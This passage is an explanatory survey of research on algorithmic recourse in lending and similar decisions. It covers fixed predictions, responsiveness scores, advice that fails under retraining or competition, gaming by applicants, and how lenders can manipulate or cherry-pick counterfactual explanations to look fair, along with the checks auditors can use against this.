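The experiments show that specific advice can stop people from looking for a better route, but not how often this happens, because Upadhyay and colleagues designed the timetables to create the conflict. The list was also unusually informative, because naming the top three of four skills in order reveals the whole ranking, which would not be true of a credit model with dozens of features. It ranked skills by their weight in the model, whereas a US notice may rank factors by how far the applicant fell short on each. Participants were also advising invented students rather than dealing with a refusal of their own. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that real life contains more circumstances that a model leaves out, so counterfactuals could fail there too. This is a good reason not to send only a single counterfactual, but it does not show that a list of reasons would work better for real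 applicants.

### When people can change different things

One remedy is to ask applicants about their circumstances. *GAM Coach* (2023) is an interactive tool that lets people say how far they could change each feature and how hard each change would be. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, its users found it helpful and preferred personalised plans to default ones. But these findings are based on users' opinions, and the tool treats features as independent of one another.

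Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, examined what happens to recourse when the search for it respects each person's limits. They distinguished changes a person cannot make from changes the person finds harder than others. They had no human participants, so they simulated people's limits and preferences, mostly at random.

The main dataset was a partly artificial set of loan data with four features that people in general could change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. One search method with full access to the causal model behind the data found successful advice for 96% of refused applicants when each could change all four features. This fell to 80% with three features, 54% with two and 22% with one. The method could recommend only profiles at least as likely as the applicant's current one, which accounts for some of the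 failures. Success rates were higher without this restriction but followed a similar trend.

A faster method that used a neural network still succeeded for 84% of applicants who could change only one feature. But only 26% of its recommendations met the same standard of likelihood, so many might be unrealistic. With either method, the average effort required to follow successful advice changed much less than these figures, so an audit that measured only effort would miss most of the problem.

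Asking people to rank the changes by difficulty had milder effects. The share of people whose advice included their least preferred change fell from 85% to about 3% with the faster method, but only from 61% to 44% with the exact method. Someone who ranks an impossible change last, instead of ruling it out, may therefore still be advised to make it. A lender that asks about preferences should ask separately what the person cannot do.

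Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worried that disadvantaged people might need recourse most often while having the least time, energy and money for it. Budde and colleagues built a simulation to show how an audit could overlook this. They assigned race at random, so that it had no connection with income or any other feature, and let each person change only two of four features. White applicants could mostly change their income and savings, while other applicants could mostly change the amount and duration of the loan. Recourse was harder and less plausible for some racial groups, and non-white women fared worst. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features would have found no difference by race.

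Budde and colleagues invented these limits, so the result does not measure the size of any real gap. It does show that a lender must find out what different people can do before it can check whether recourse is equally available. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could share the burden for people who cannot act on any advice, though this would give people a reason to exaggerate their limits.

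## Decisions that no available action can change

Some refused applicants have no recourse. Suppose Ana's lender gave at most 8 points for income and 5 for savings. She already has all 8 points for income, so with one missed payment on file, the most she could score is 8 + 5 − 4 = 9. The lender would refuse her however much she earned or saved. An unfavourable prediction that no action in the person's action set can change is called a fixed prediction. Ana's refusal letter could look the same as before, even though she now has no recourse.

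A search may fail to find an action that would change the decision even when one exists. Proving that none exists requires ruling out every action the person could take.

### Listing every record a person can reach

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, do this with a reachable set, which contains every record the person could end up with:

R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

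A computer lists these records and runs the model on each one. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it approves none, a complete list proves that the refusal is fixed, but an incomplete list is inconclusive.

Their example is a lender that knows only two facts about each of 150 people, both of which can change from no to yes but never back:

| Applied before | Aged 60 or over | Repaid | Did not repay | Most accurate decision |
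|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

The most accurate model that uses only these two facts refuses only the last group. It makes 48 mistakes, whereas approving everyone would lead to 60. But the 42 people in that group cannot get younger or undo an earlier application, so their reachable set contains only the record they already have. They therefore cannot change their refusal, although nobody intended this and 15 of them would repay.

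Real records have dozens of features, so the list of records a person can reach may be very long. Kothari and colleagues use an optimiser to find the smallest possible action, add the resulting record to the list, forbid that action and repeat until no actions remain. To save time, they split the features into groups that do not constrain each other, list each group separately and combine the results. The list depends on the person, not the model, so a lender can reuse it for every model it considers. However, each feature must have a limited number of values, so incomes must be sorted into bands. The effects of each action must also be certain.

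A lender can sometimes establish that Ana has recourse without examining the model itself. Suppose she could reach the records of 10% of the people in a dataset who repaid. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 10% of those who repaid must approve at least one of the records she could reach, so she has recourse. This only helps if the dataset contains enough people whose records she could reach.

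### What audits of credit data found

Kothari and colleagues tried the check on three public credit datasets. On each, they trained a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features much as Ana's lender does, and XGBoost and random forest models, which combine many decision trees. They included only limits they considered true of everyone, such as that nobody can change their age. The table shows the share of refused applicants who had no recourse.

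| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

A lender can sometimes reduce these numbers without losing accuracy by choosing a different model. On the home-equity data, XGBoost left fewer people without recourse than the random forest and was about as good at telling who would repay. The chance of ranking a random person who repaid above a random person who did not was 78.8% for XGBoost and 78.5% for the random forest. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest left almost nobody without recourse, but it was clearly less accurate, at 79.3% on the same measure compared with 84.4% for the other two models.

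The audit also tested two common tools for generating advice: the method of Ustun and colleagues and a program called DiCE. Depending on the dataset, model and tool, between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people received advice that was impossible to follow. The tools handled limits on single features but not connections between features. For example, a tool may advise someone to hold three credit cards but owe money on five, because it treats the two numbers separately. With XGBoost on the home-equity data, DiCE gave impossible advice to 42.1% of refused people. It found no advice for another 42.7%, although about half of that group did have recourse.

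Studies that assume simple limits on what people can change are likely to overstate how many have recourse. When Ustun and colleagues' method only had to keep unchangeable features fixed and respect whole numbers and basic bounds, it found an action for 99.9% of the home-equity applicants whom the logistic regression refused, but nearly all of these actions were impossible. The figure fell to 85.9% when some features could also change in only one direction. In fact, only 77.8% of the refused applicants had recourse.

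These figures don't measure how many people real lenders refuse in this way, because the refusals came from models that the researchers trained themselves. Small differences in training can change the results a great deal. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) used the same home-equity data and the same three kinds of model. Its results for logistic regression and the random forest matched the earlier figures exactly, but its XGBoost model left 53.1% of refused applicants without recourse instead of 22.3%.

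The limits on what applicants can change are also open to dispute. Kothari and colleagues treated the size and length of a German loan as unchangeable, yet Karimi and colleagues advised one German applicant to borrow less over a shorter period. In the home-equity data, an outside credit score stayed the same even if the applicant reduced her debts. Assumptions like these make fixed refusals look more common than they are, but the audit also left out personal limits that would make fixed refusals more common.

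The public data show that ordinary training can produce refusals that no action available to the applicant can change, without anyone noticing. To find out how often this happens at a particular bank, someone would have to run the check on that bank's own model and applicants.

### Reasons that cannot help

People with recourse can still receive a list of reasons that is no use for finding it. Cheon and colleagues measure this with a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval:

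responsiveness of feature j = approved records reachable by changing j ÷ all records reachable by changing j

In one example, a lender refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The applicant could cut the number of loans to two, one or none. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of these three changes lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

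Cheon and colleagues then generated lists of four reasons with SHAP and LIME, two methods for working out how much each feature counted. With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists included no feature that could bring approval if changed alone. Much of this was unavoidable, because 22.2% of refused applicants had no recourse and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. Changing one feature would have been enough for the remaining 41.0%, but the SHAP lists included such a feature for just over half of them, and the LIME lists for fewer than one in five.

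Leaving out unchangeable features before ranking the rest helped only a little, and 70.3% of SHAP lists still contained nothing useful. The results were better on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where 46.8% of ordinary SHAP lists and 65.5% of LIME lists contained nothing useful.

Someone who changes a responsive feature may still not get approved if they don't know how far to change it. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset with exact amounts instead of bands, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. Cutting this to 66% would have brought approval, but cutting it to 55% would not. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and a change in income would have brought approval only if it was a drop of at least $581. Few people would guess this from a letter that only named income as a reason.

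One weakness of responsiveness scores is that they count every possible change equally, however hard it is. Suppose Ana's original lender assumes that she could raise her income by up to $100,000 in steps of $10,000, and her savings by up to $10,000 in steps of $1,000. Nine of the ten income changes would be enough for approval, but only eight of the ten savings changes would, so income gets the higher score. Yet saving $3,000 is probably much easier for her than earning $20,000 more. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting changes by how hard they are, but then the lender again has to know how hard each change is for Ana.

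Each score also covers only one feature. If every feature scores zero, the person may be unable to change the refusal, or may need to change several things at once, as when benefit rules contain several independent grounds for refusal.

Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders could withhold explanations from people with fixed predictions and alert developers or regulators instead. Alerting developers or regulators is sensible, but lenders should still give applicants the reasons. US law requires this, and reasons are useful for more than recourse, because a refusal that is fixed given the record on file may rest on a mistake in that record. If Ana's lender capped its points and her file wrongly listed a missed payment, correcting the file would raise her score from 7 to 11, while no other change could raise it above 9. She would need to see the reason to find the mistake. A better letter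 would give the reasons and add that no change open to her would alter the decision.

### Checking whole groups

A lender that checks only the people in its data may miss future applicants who have no recourse. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore check every possible person in a group at once. A group is responsive if all of its possible members have recourse and confined if none do, though many groups are neither.

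For example, suppose no applicant to Ana's original lender could raise their income above $60,000 or their savings above $10,000. The highest possible score would then be 12 + 10, minus 4 for each missed payment. That maximum is 10 with three missed payments, which is just enough, and 6 with four. The lender can therefore conclude, without looking at any individual applicant, that everyone with four or more missed payments has a fixed refusal.

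Lawless and colleagues automate this reasoning. Their program searches for the widest range of values for each feature within which nobody can pass, and for a combination of the limits that proves nobody can. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a proof exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The method takes a few seconds per group, but it works only for linear models, such as the one Ana's lender uses.

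Lawless and colleagues divided the home-equity data into 155 groups that shared the same unchangeable features. An audit of the training data alone wrongly cleared 37.4% of the groups, finding no fixed refusals although some possible member would have one. This figure may overstate the problem, because some possible members may not match any real person. Only 1.9% of the groups passed the audit but contained a real person, held out of the training data, with a fixed refusal. The 37.4% figure matters more for a lender that will use the model on far more people than the training data included.

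Group checks also let outsiders audit a model without personal data. A Pennsylvania sentencing tool adds up points for 37 features and classes offenders with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. Using only the scoring rules, Lawless and colleagues held age and gender fixed and let criminal history take any possible value. They found two groups that the tool could never class as low-risk, including men aged 21 to 25.

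Ustun coauthored this paper and those by Kothari and Cheon, and all three use the home-equity data. They extend one line of work and do not independently confirm each other.

### Advice that expires

These checks assume that the model stays the same, but applicants need time to act. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) write that shifts in the training data, the model or the pool of applicants can invalidate advice in the meantime.

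Suppose a recession begins while Ana is saving. People with savings like hers start to default more often, so the lender retrains its model on newer data and now gives only 0.8 points for each $1,000. She returns with $6,000, exactly as advised, and scores 8 + 4.8 − 4 = 8.8. She would have needed $7,500. The lender could have told her to save $7,500 from the start, but if the recession had not come, she would have put off her plans to save $1,500 she did not need. (Applicants who follow advice can also cause the retraining that defeats it, which is a matter for the section on gaming.)

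Kothari and colleagues found that equally accurate models can leave quite different people without recourse, so an applicant who can do nothing to reverse a refusal now may be able to get a loan after the lender replaces its model. A lender should therefore tell such applicants that nothing they do will help under the current model, not that they can never get a loan.

### Advice that fails because places are limited

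A lender can protect Ana from changes to its model by promising to honour its advice, but this is much harder for an employer with two vacancies. Ceccon and colleagues describe four people who apply for two places. The two who miss out receive advice on how to reach a score of 0.51, the threshold for acceptance. Both reach that score and apply again, but two new people also apply, and one of them scores higher. This leaves one place for the two people who followed the advice, although it would have worked for either of them alone.

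In Ceccon and colleagues' simulations, only about 40% of applicants who carried out standard advice and reapplied were accepted. Adding a fixed margin to the target score made the advice more reliable but harder to follow. Their own method learns how high to set the target from the simulated applicants' behaviour, and favours changes that are easier to make. At any given level of reliability, more applicants could follow its advice than advice from the alternatives. But fewer applicants managed to carry out the advice as it had to be more reliable and last longer. The applicants were artificial, with assumed chances of success and of giving up, so the 40% is not an estimate for any real employer.

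In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) studied what happens when a decision maker always accepts the same share of people. People who followed advice to reach the old threshold had to put in effort, but their chances were barely better than if they had done nothing. Those accepted the first time score above the old threshold and are still competing, so people who only just reach it rank behind them.

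Higher targets helped people who were initially refused, but took places from people who had been accepted. One simulation used census data from California, treated a high predicted income as a sign of being qualified, and accepted 40% of people. When Jabbari allowed people to make larger changes, the share of initially refused people who got in rose from 9.6% to 51.4%. Those initially refused made up 60% of the population, so they must have taken about three quarters of the places. Most of the people accepted at first therefore lost their places, even though their own records had not got worse.

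The benefits can also be unequal. In a simulation with another income dataset, the method recommended action to 83.9% of eligible men but 66.7% of eligible women. Acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points among the men who had missed out and by 11 among the women. Jabbari had not set the method to treat groups equally.

Competition can reduce the benefit of recourse even when there are enough places for everyone. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, simulated 200 people whom all of 15 lenders had refused, with 200 places shared among the lenders. Individual advice would send each person to the lender that requires the smallest change, but the popular lenders fill up. Even when a central planner assigned people to lenders in the best possible way, they got only 84.1% of the benefit they would have had if everyone could have followed their individual advice.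 In a version with criminal-justice data, the figure was 83.2%. Moving a moderate number of places to the more popular lenders raised these figures to 94.8% and 93.1%.

These are best cases, because people choosing for themselves could not do better than the planner. Competing banks have no planner who could move loans between them. The percentages also depend on how quickly the benefit is assumed to shrink as the required effort grows. Khotanlou and colleagues tried giving more weight to the people worst off. In one test, this doubled the lowest benefit that anyone with a place received and reduced the total by only 3.4%.

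Competition probably matters less for loans than for jobs, university places or social housing, because a lender can often approve one more good applicant. Where places are limited, a decision maker could say what score was enough last time and how many people with that score got in, but it should not present the score as a guarantee.

### When a fixed refusal is wanted, and when it wrongs someone

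Sometimes a decision maker wants predictions that people cannot change. A spam filter, for example, is of little use if a spammer can get past it by rewording the message. Kothari and colleagues point out that the same check can test for this weakness. The action set then contains the superficial changes a spammer could make, and the filter is vulnerable if any of them gets the message through.

Lawless and colleagues tested a model for detecting automated Twitter accounts, and 55.3% of the accounts in their data had fixed predictions. This is useful if those accounts are bots, but the features that stop a bot from disguising itself also stop a wrongly flagged person from changing the prediction. A clinic whose appointment reminders look like spam has the same problem. Giving every sender a way to change the prediction would defeat the purpose of the spam filter, so the clinic needs someone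 to review its case and correct the mistake.

Kothari and colleagues argue that lending and hiring are different, because society has reason to protect access to them even at a cost. In their own example, approving the 42 refused people would require the lender to make 27 bad loans in order to make 15 good ones. It is hard to say that a lender wrongs people merely by declining to do that.

Instead of refusing or approving all 42, however, the lender could collect another fact, such as savings, or offer small trial loans to find out who repays. If it does neither, it will never learn from its repayment figures that it was wrong about the 15. Kothari and colleagues connect this problem to the 26 million Americans whom lenders call "credit invisible" because their creditworthiness is unknown. A fixed refusal is most clearly unfair when it rests on something the person did not choose, such as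 age, and the decision maker could get better evidence at a reasonable cost but does not try.

What the person loses and whether they have alternatives also matter. Someone whom one lender will always refuse may get a loan from another, unless the others rely on the same score. A man of 25 will leave the Pennsylvania tool's confined group on his next birthday, but a judge may already have sentenced him by then. According to Lawless and colleagues, a model for allocating donated livers in the United Kingdom ruled out all young patients, however ill they were. Some of those patients could not have waited until they were older.

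A decision can be unfair even when people have recourse. A lender could require women to save $10,000 more than men, and every woman able to save that much would have recourse. A check for recourse would find nothing wrong with this model, because it tests only whether applicants can reach an approved record, not whether the lender had any right to demand the change.

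## Gaming by applicants and by decision makers

Ana can take an action that gets her approved without making her more likely to repay a loan. Suppose she borrows $3,000 from her sister, applies again with $6,000 in her account, and returns the money a week later. Her score rises from 7 to 10, and the lender approves her.

This is gaming, which means changing the model's prediction without changing the quality it is meant to predict. Improvement means changing the quality itself. If Ana moves to a better-paid job, she can afford larger repayments, and her score rises as a result.

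The distinction does not depend on what the person intends. Someone who takes cough drops before a Covid symptom check may only want to stop coughing, but the drops can change the prediction without affecting the infection. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) avoids the word "gaming" for people who follow a lender's advice, because they may act in good faith and still be no more likely to repay.

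### Causes and effects

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, illustrate the difference between gaming and real improvement with the example of a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software engineering jobs. A master's degree is a cause of programming skill, and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is an effect of it. Both help the model predict who is skilled. Studying for a degree teaches applicants to program, but they can run a tool that posts to GitHub every day without learning anything.

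Savings are harder to classify. They partly cause repayment, because they help Ana pay in a bad month, and partly result from the careful habits that also make people repay. A lender that checks only her balance on the day she applies cannot tell whether she saved $3,000 over a year and will keep it, or borrowed it for a week and has neither the habits nor any savings to fall back on.

Computer scientists have studied such behaviour since at least 2016 under the name strategic classification. They usually treat applicants as opponents and try to build models that withstand manipulation, whereas researchers on recourse try to help applicants. Fokkema and colleagues point out that both groups use a refused loan applicant as their standard example.

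### Advice that defeats itself

A recession can make a lender's advice fail, but so can the applicants who follow it. If many people borrow money for a week, savings stop predicting repayment in the lender's data. When the lender retrains its model, it may drop savings and approve applicants if

2 × income − 4 × missed payments ≥ 7

The lender lowers the threshold by the 3 points that the average applicant had for savings. Ana now scores 8 − 4 = 4, so the lender refuses her again. It also refuses someone with the same income and missed payment who really saved the $3,000. The applicants did not need to coordinate for this to happen, because the lender had sent them all the same advice.

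König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it survives its own effects. Let L̂(x) be the original model's decision on a record x, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let L̂ᵐ(x) be the decision of the best possible model retrained on a mixture of old records and records of people who followed the advice. A method of giving advice is performatively valid for a set of records if

L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x)

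for every record in the set and every possible mixture. In other words, the new model must approve every record in the set that the old one approved, however many people followed the advice. The method fails for Ana because her record with $6,000 in savings passed under the old model but not under the new one.

They compare three kinds of advice. Each finds the cheapest change that meets a condition:

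| Kind of advice | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Cheapest new record x′ | L̂(x′) = 1 |
| Causal recourse | Cheapest action a | P(L̂(xᵖ) = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Cheapest action a | P(Lᵖ = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |

Here do(a) means that the person takes action a, xᵖ is the person's record afterwards, and t is the required chance of success. L without the hat is the person's true qualification status, so Lᵖ = 1 means that the person really is qualified after acting.

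The conditions for causal and improvement-focused recourse look almost the same, but the first requires that the lender will probably approve Ana, and the second requires that she will probably repay. Borrowing from her sister could meet the first condition but not the second. If the model is accurate, it will approve most people who have become able to repay, so improvement-focused advice usually brings approval too.

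### Why advice stops working

König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if, among people with the same record, those who acted on it are as likely to be qualified as those who did not. A lender could check this by marking the applicants who followed its advice and comparing their repayments with those of other borrowers whose records look the same. If the followers default more often, the advice probably encourages gaming. The check is slow because the lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

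If no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the variables, advice can become invalid in only two ways. One is that people act on an effect of the outcome being predicted. In an example from the paper, patients in a closed psychiatric facility ask to spend a day outside, and a model decides using a general risk score and a quick test of their mood that day. If refused patients learn to give better answers on the test, the test becomes less informative and the retrained model relies more on the general score. The retrained model then refuses everyone who followed the advice but has an unfavourable general score.

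The other is that the refusal or the advice depends on an effect, even if people act only on causes. Suppose half of the applicants for an engineering job have a degree. All of these graduates are active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, the 45% who are qualified are active and the rest are not. A model that approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified therefore refuses only the inactive applicants without a degree.

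Now suppose all the refused applicants get degrees. Their records look like those of other graduates, but only 18% of them are qualified, because they have less of the autonomy that also makes a good engineer. If they make up a fifth of the data when the company retrains its model, the share of graduates who are qualified falls to about 43%. The new model refuses every graduate, including those the old model approved.

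An improvement-focused method would not have recommended the degree if the method required at least an even chance of success and accounted for what each refused applicant's record showed. A simpler version that relies on average effects might still have recommended the degree, because 55% of graduates are qualified.

A company could avoid both problems by leaving effects out of its model, but this might make the model much less accurate. König and colleagues also prove that advice to change only causes stays valid if the unrecorded influences are new each time, as the weather is on the day of a mood test. It also stays valid if those influences combine with the other variables in a simple way, such as by addition, so that a person's new record contains as much information about the influences as the old one did.

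### The admissions experiment

To see how much this matters, König and colleagues used college admissions data to build a model that predicts whether students will get good grades in their first year. They simulated refused applicants who followed each kind of advice, then retrained the model on a dataset in which a third of the records were these applicants' new ones. The table shows how these applicants' acceptance rate changed when the new model replaced the old one.

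| Kind of advice | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | −81 percentage points |
| Causal recourse | −79 to −81 percentage points |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 0 |

The results were similar in four of five artificial settings, where acceptance fell by 85 to 98 points with counterfactual or causal advice. In the fifth, it fell by 1 to 16 points. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance did not fall in any of the five settings.

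The experiment shows that the problem can be severe, but not how severe it usually is. Each setting had only one cause and one effect, and the researchers assumed that the effect was easier to change. Both counterfactual and causal advice therefore targeted the effect, but they might have targeted the cause if it had been easier to change. The assumption is often realistic, since running a tool on GitHub is easier than getting a degree. But real models use many features, and not all applicants follow the advice they receive.

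To give advice that helps applicants become more likely to repay, a lender must also know what causes repayment, which is harder than knowing what predicts it. A lender that mistakes an effect for a cause will give the wrong advice with more confidence.

### What recourse costs the lender

Recourse can lead a lender to make more mistakes even if every applicant who follows the lender's advice becomes more likely to repay. Fokkema and colleagues call applicants "compliant" if their chance of repaying rises to match their new record, and "defiant" if that chance stays the same.

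Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance. It tells them the smallest change that would get them approved, and all of them make that change. Their records now just reach the threshold, where the model is least certain.

| | People who would repay | Lender's decision | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 10 | Refuses all 100 | 10 |
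| Advice, compliant applicants | 50 | Approves all 100 | 50 |
| Advice, defiant applicants | 10 | Approves all 100 | 90 |

Fokkema and colleagues prove that such advice always increases the error rate if the model was initially the most accurate one possible and at least some refused people follow it. In one simulated example with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, the error rate rose from about 10% to 31% with compliant applicants and to 50% with defiant ones.

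Fokkema and colleagues tested the case of compliant applicants on three real datasets, using a separate model to estimate whether people would have had good outcomes after following the advice. On census data, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21% to 30% when the advice came from the search method of Wachter and colleagues. The rate also rose in most other cases on that dataset and on home-equity loans, but for one model based on decision trees it fell from 15% to 5%. Results on the third dataset, of consumer credit, were inconclusive. They suggest that such exceptions arise when a model is not very accurate about the people it refuses.

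They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. This is too strong for compliant applicants, because it rests on counting mistakes rather than harm. A threshold of 50% makes sense if a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses. With compliant applicants, the lender in the table gains on 50 loans and loses on 50, so it breaks even, as it did when it refused everyone, and 40 more people have become able to repay. The harm falls on the 50 who default on loans they would not otherwise have received. With defiant applicants, the lender also loses money.

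The extra mistakes also come from advice that aims only for the threshold. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that a method could avoid them by considering the chance of repayment, as improvement-focused recourse does. If the lender required a 90% chance of repayment, 90 of the 100 would repay and the lender would make 10 mistakes, as before, but applicants would have to do more to get a loan.

Lenders can also protect themselves by raising the threshold. Suppose Ana's lender expects applicants to raise their scores by up to 3 points if it tells them how, so it moves the threshold from 10 to 13. People who score 10, and would have passed before, now have to earn 3 more points. Ana has 7, so 3 more points are no longer enough for her. The lender ends up approving and refusing the same people as before it offered advice. Successful applicants who make only cosmetic changes have done the extra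 work for nothing, though the lender gets safer borrowers if the changes are real.

An auditor could detect this by running earlier applications through the new model. If people who used to pass now fail, and borrowers like them have not started to default more often, the lender has probably tightened its approval criteria to offset the advice it gave applicants.

In a plain-language summary of *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, Fokkema (2023) notes that counterfactuals can still show how a model works to people who don't need to act on them. Used this way, they leave applicants' records unchanged, so they don't create these problems.

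### Looking for a rule that lasts

A lender could try to end the cycle of advice, gaming and retraining by finding a stable rule. A rule is stable if the lender gets the same rule back when it retrains on the data of people who responded to it. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study when this is possible. In their model, the lender recommends the action a that maximises

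w · (x + Δx(a)) − c(a)/κ

Here w is the list of points per feature, Δx(a) is the change in the person's record, including any knock-on effects, and c(a) is the cost of the action. A higher κ means people respond more strongly. The action may also change the person's true quality. The lender retrains on the resulting records and outcomes, gives new advice, and repeats the process.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that the rule settles if κ is small enough. κ must be smaller when changes are easy to make or spread widely from one feature to others. On partly artificial loan data with seven features, the rule settled under full retraining for small values of κ but not for 5, 10 or 15. On data from 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled for every value tested. Stable rules predicted outcomes better than a rule trained without regard to people's responses, and their advantage grew with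 κ.

These results are encouraging, but the proof guarantees success only when κ is below about one hundred-millionth, so it does not explain most of the test results. The method also assumes that the model is a weighted sum and that the lender knows the causal relations between features. A stable rule can still refuse many people who would repay, so a lender would have to check for this separately.

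### Secrecy and bad measures

Lenders rarely prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. Applicants can guess that lenders like savings, and König and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate a model without direct access to it. Secrecy also stops honest applicants from improving, because they can't work towards a standard they don't know, and it favours those with a friend at the bank or a paid adviser. In the United States, lenders have to give their principal reasons for denying credit anyway.

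It is usually better to make a feature harder to fake. For example, a lender could use Ana's average balance over six months instead of her balance on one day. Borrowing $3,000 for a week would then add only about $115 to the average. Using an average can also hurt honest applicants, such as someone who has just sold a car and plans to keep the money. But a lender can make an exception for someone who shows where the money came from, whereas it can't help people who never learn what to aim for.

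Some gaming seems fair. Suppose a company predicts programmers' skill from their GitHub activity, and a skilled programmer has none because her employer keeps its code private. If she uses a tool to generate activity, she is gaming by definition, because she changes the prediction without becoming more skilled. But she corrects a wrong prediction. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's objection that recourse shifts responsibility to the applicant also applies here. If a company uses a poor measure of skill, it should fix the measure instead of expecting applicants to use their own time to satisfy it.

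Gaming also affects other applicants. A person who earns $30,000, has $5,000 in real savings and has never missed a payment scored 11 under the original rule of Ana's lender. After gaming leads the lender to drop savings from the rule, this person scores 6 and can't get a loan. The people who borrowed money for a week to inflate their savings caused that refusal, even if they would all have repaid their loans.

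The objection to gaming therefore depends partly on how bad the measure is. If a feature doesn't predict repayment, nobody has a good claim to benefit from it, and other applicants lose little when people game it. If it is imperfect but informative, gaming it harms the people it described correctly. Gaming may also involve a lie, such as claiming borrowed money as one's own. A bad measure makes the lie easier to excuse, but it is still a lie. People who only follow a lender's advice are in a different position, because the lender chose what to recommend.

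### Models built to look fair

Decision makers can also manipulate explanations to change how fair a model looks without changing how it treats people. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration.

An auditor might check whether a model offers two groups equally easy recourse by searching for a counterfactual for each refused person and comparing the average size of the changes. Common search methods can stop at a change that isn't the smallest, and a dishonest lender can train its model to exploit this. The search then finds only large changes for both groups when it starts from people's true records, but much smaller ones when it starts from slightly altered records. The lender secretly makes this alteration for the group it favours. In one illustration, adding half a year to a man's age was enough for the search to find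 a smaller change.

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about violent crime in US communities, where the protected group was communities with a black majority. With the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the average change needed was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. After the secret alteration, the average for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. With other search methods and on German credit data, the alteration made the change needed by the favoured group 1.8 to 4.5 times smaller. The manipulated models were usually about as accurate as ordinary ones, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect them.

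The best defence tested was adding random noise to the search's starting point. In one test, this reduced the favoured group's advantage from about 20 times to 1.2 times. Using fewer features or a smaller model also helped, although a much smaller model was less accurate. The attack assumes that the lender knows which search method the auditor will use, so an auditor can get some protection by keeping the method private.

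If there are few enough possible records, an auditor could also use Kothari and colleagues' complete lists of the records an applicant can reach, which are certain to include the smallest change. A simpler check is to compare the changes offered in applicants' letters with those found by a search on their true records. If men's letters consistently offer easier changes than the search finds, the lender may have altered the men's records before writing the letters.

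A decision maker can manipulate lists of reasons in a similar way. SHAP and LIME, which produce such lists, test a model on altered records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe earlier work showing that a model can discriminate against real people but behave well on these artificial records, so that its explanations look unbiased. Auditors therefore need to examine decisions about real applicants as well as explanations.

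### Choosing a convenient truth

A lender doesn't need to build a deceptive model if it can choose among many true explanations. It may choose one to hide discrimination or to make money. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes paying for explanations by combining them with automated advertising. A company paid this way would have a reason to prefer advice that matches a product, such as a savings account or a training course.

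Hinns and colleagues define this kind of selection precisely. A lender first specifies which models and search methods it uses and how it ranks the resulting counterfactuals. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first. In one of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the counterfactuals that would get her a loan are:

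| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the lender has committed to sending the explanation with the fewest changes, it must send the one that mentions gender. Sending the other would be cherry-picking. But the lender could look at both and then claim that it ranks counterfactuals by distance. The claim would be hard to disprove because distance is a common and reasonable measure.

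Hinns and colleagues consider auditors with full access to the procedure, partial access, or access only to the explanations. Even with full access, cherry-picking is difficult to detect. Ordinary choices about how to run the search often change the size, realism and simplicity of the explanations more than cherry-picking does, so cherry-picked explanations don't stand out. An auditor may even reproduce an explanation without learning that the lender discarded a better one.

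They therefore recommend reproducible and standardised procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards. This supports Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's proposal that developers register their method in advance. To work, the registration has to include the ranking rule, the tie-breaking method and any random settings. An auditor can then rerun the procedure on a sample of cases and check whether the lender sent the explanation that ranked first.

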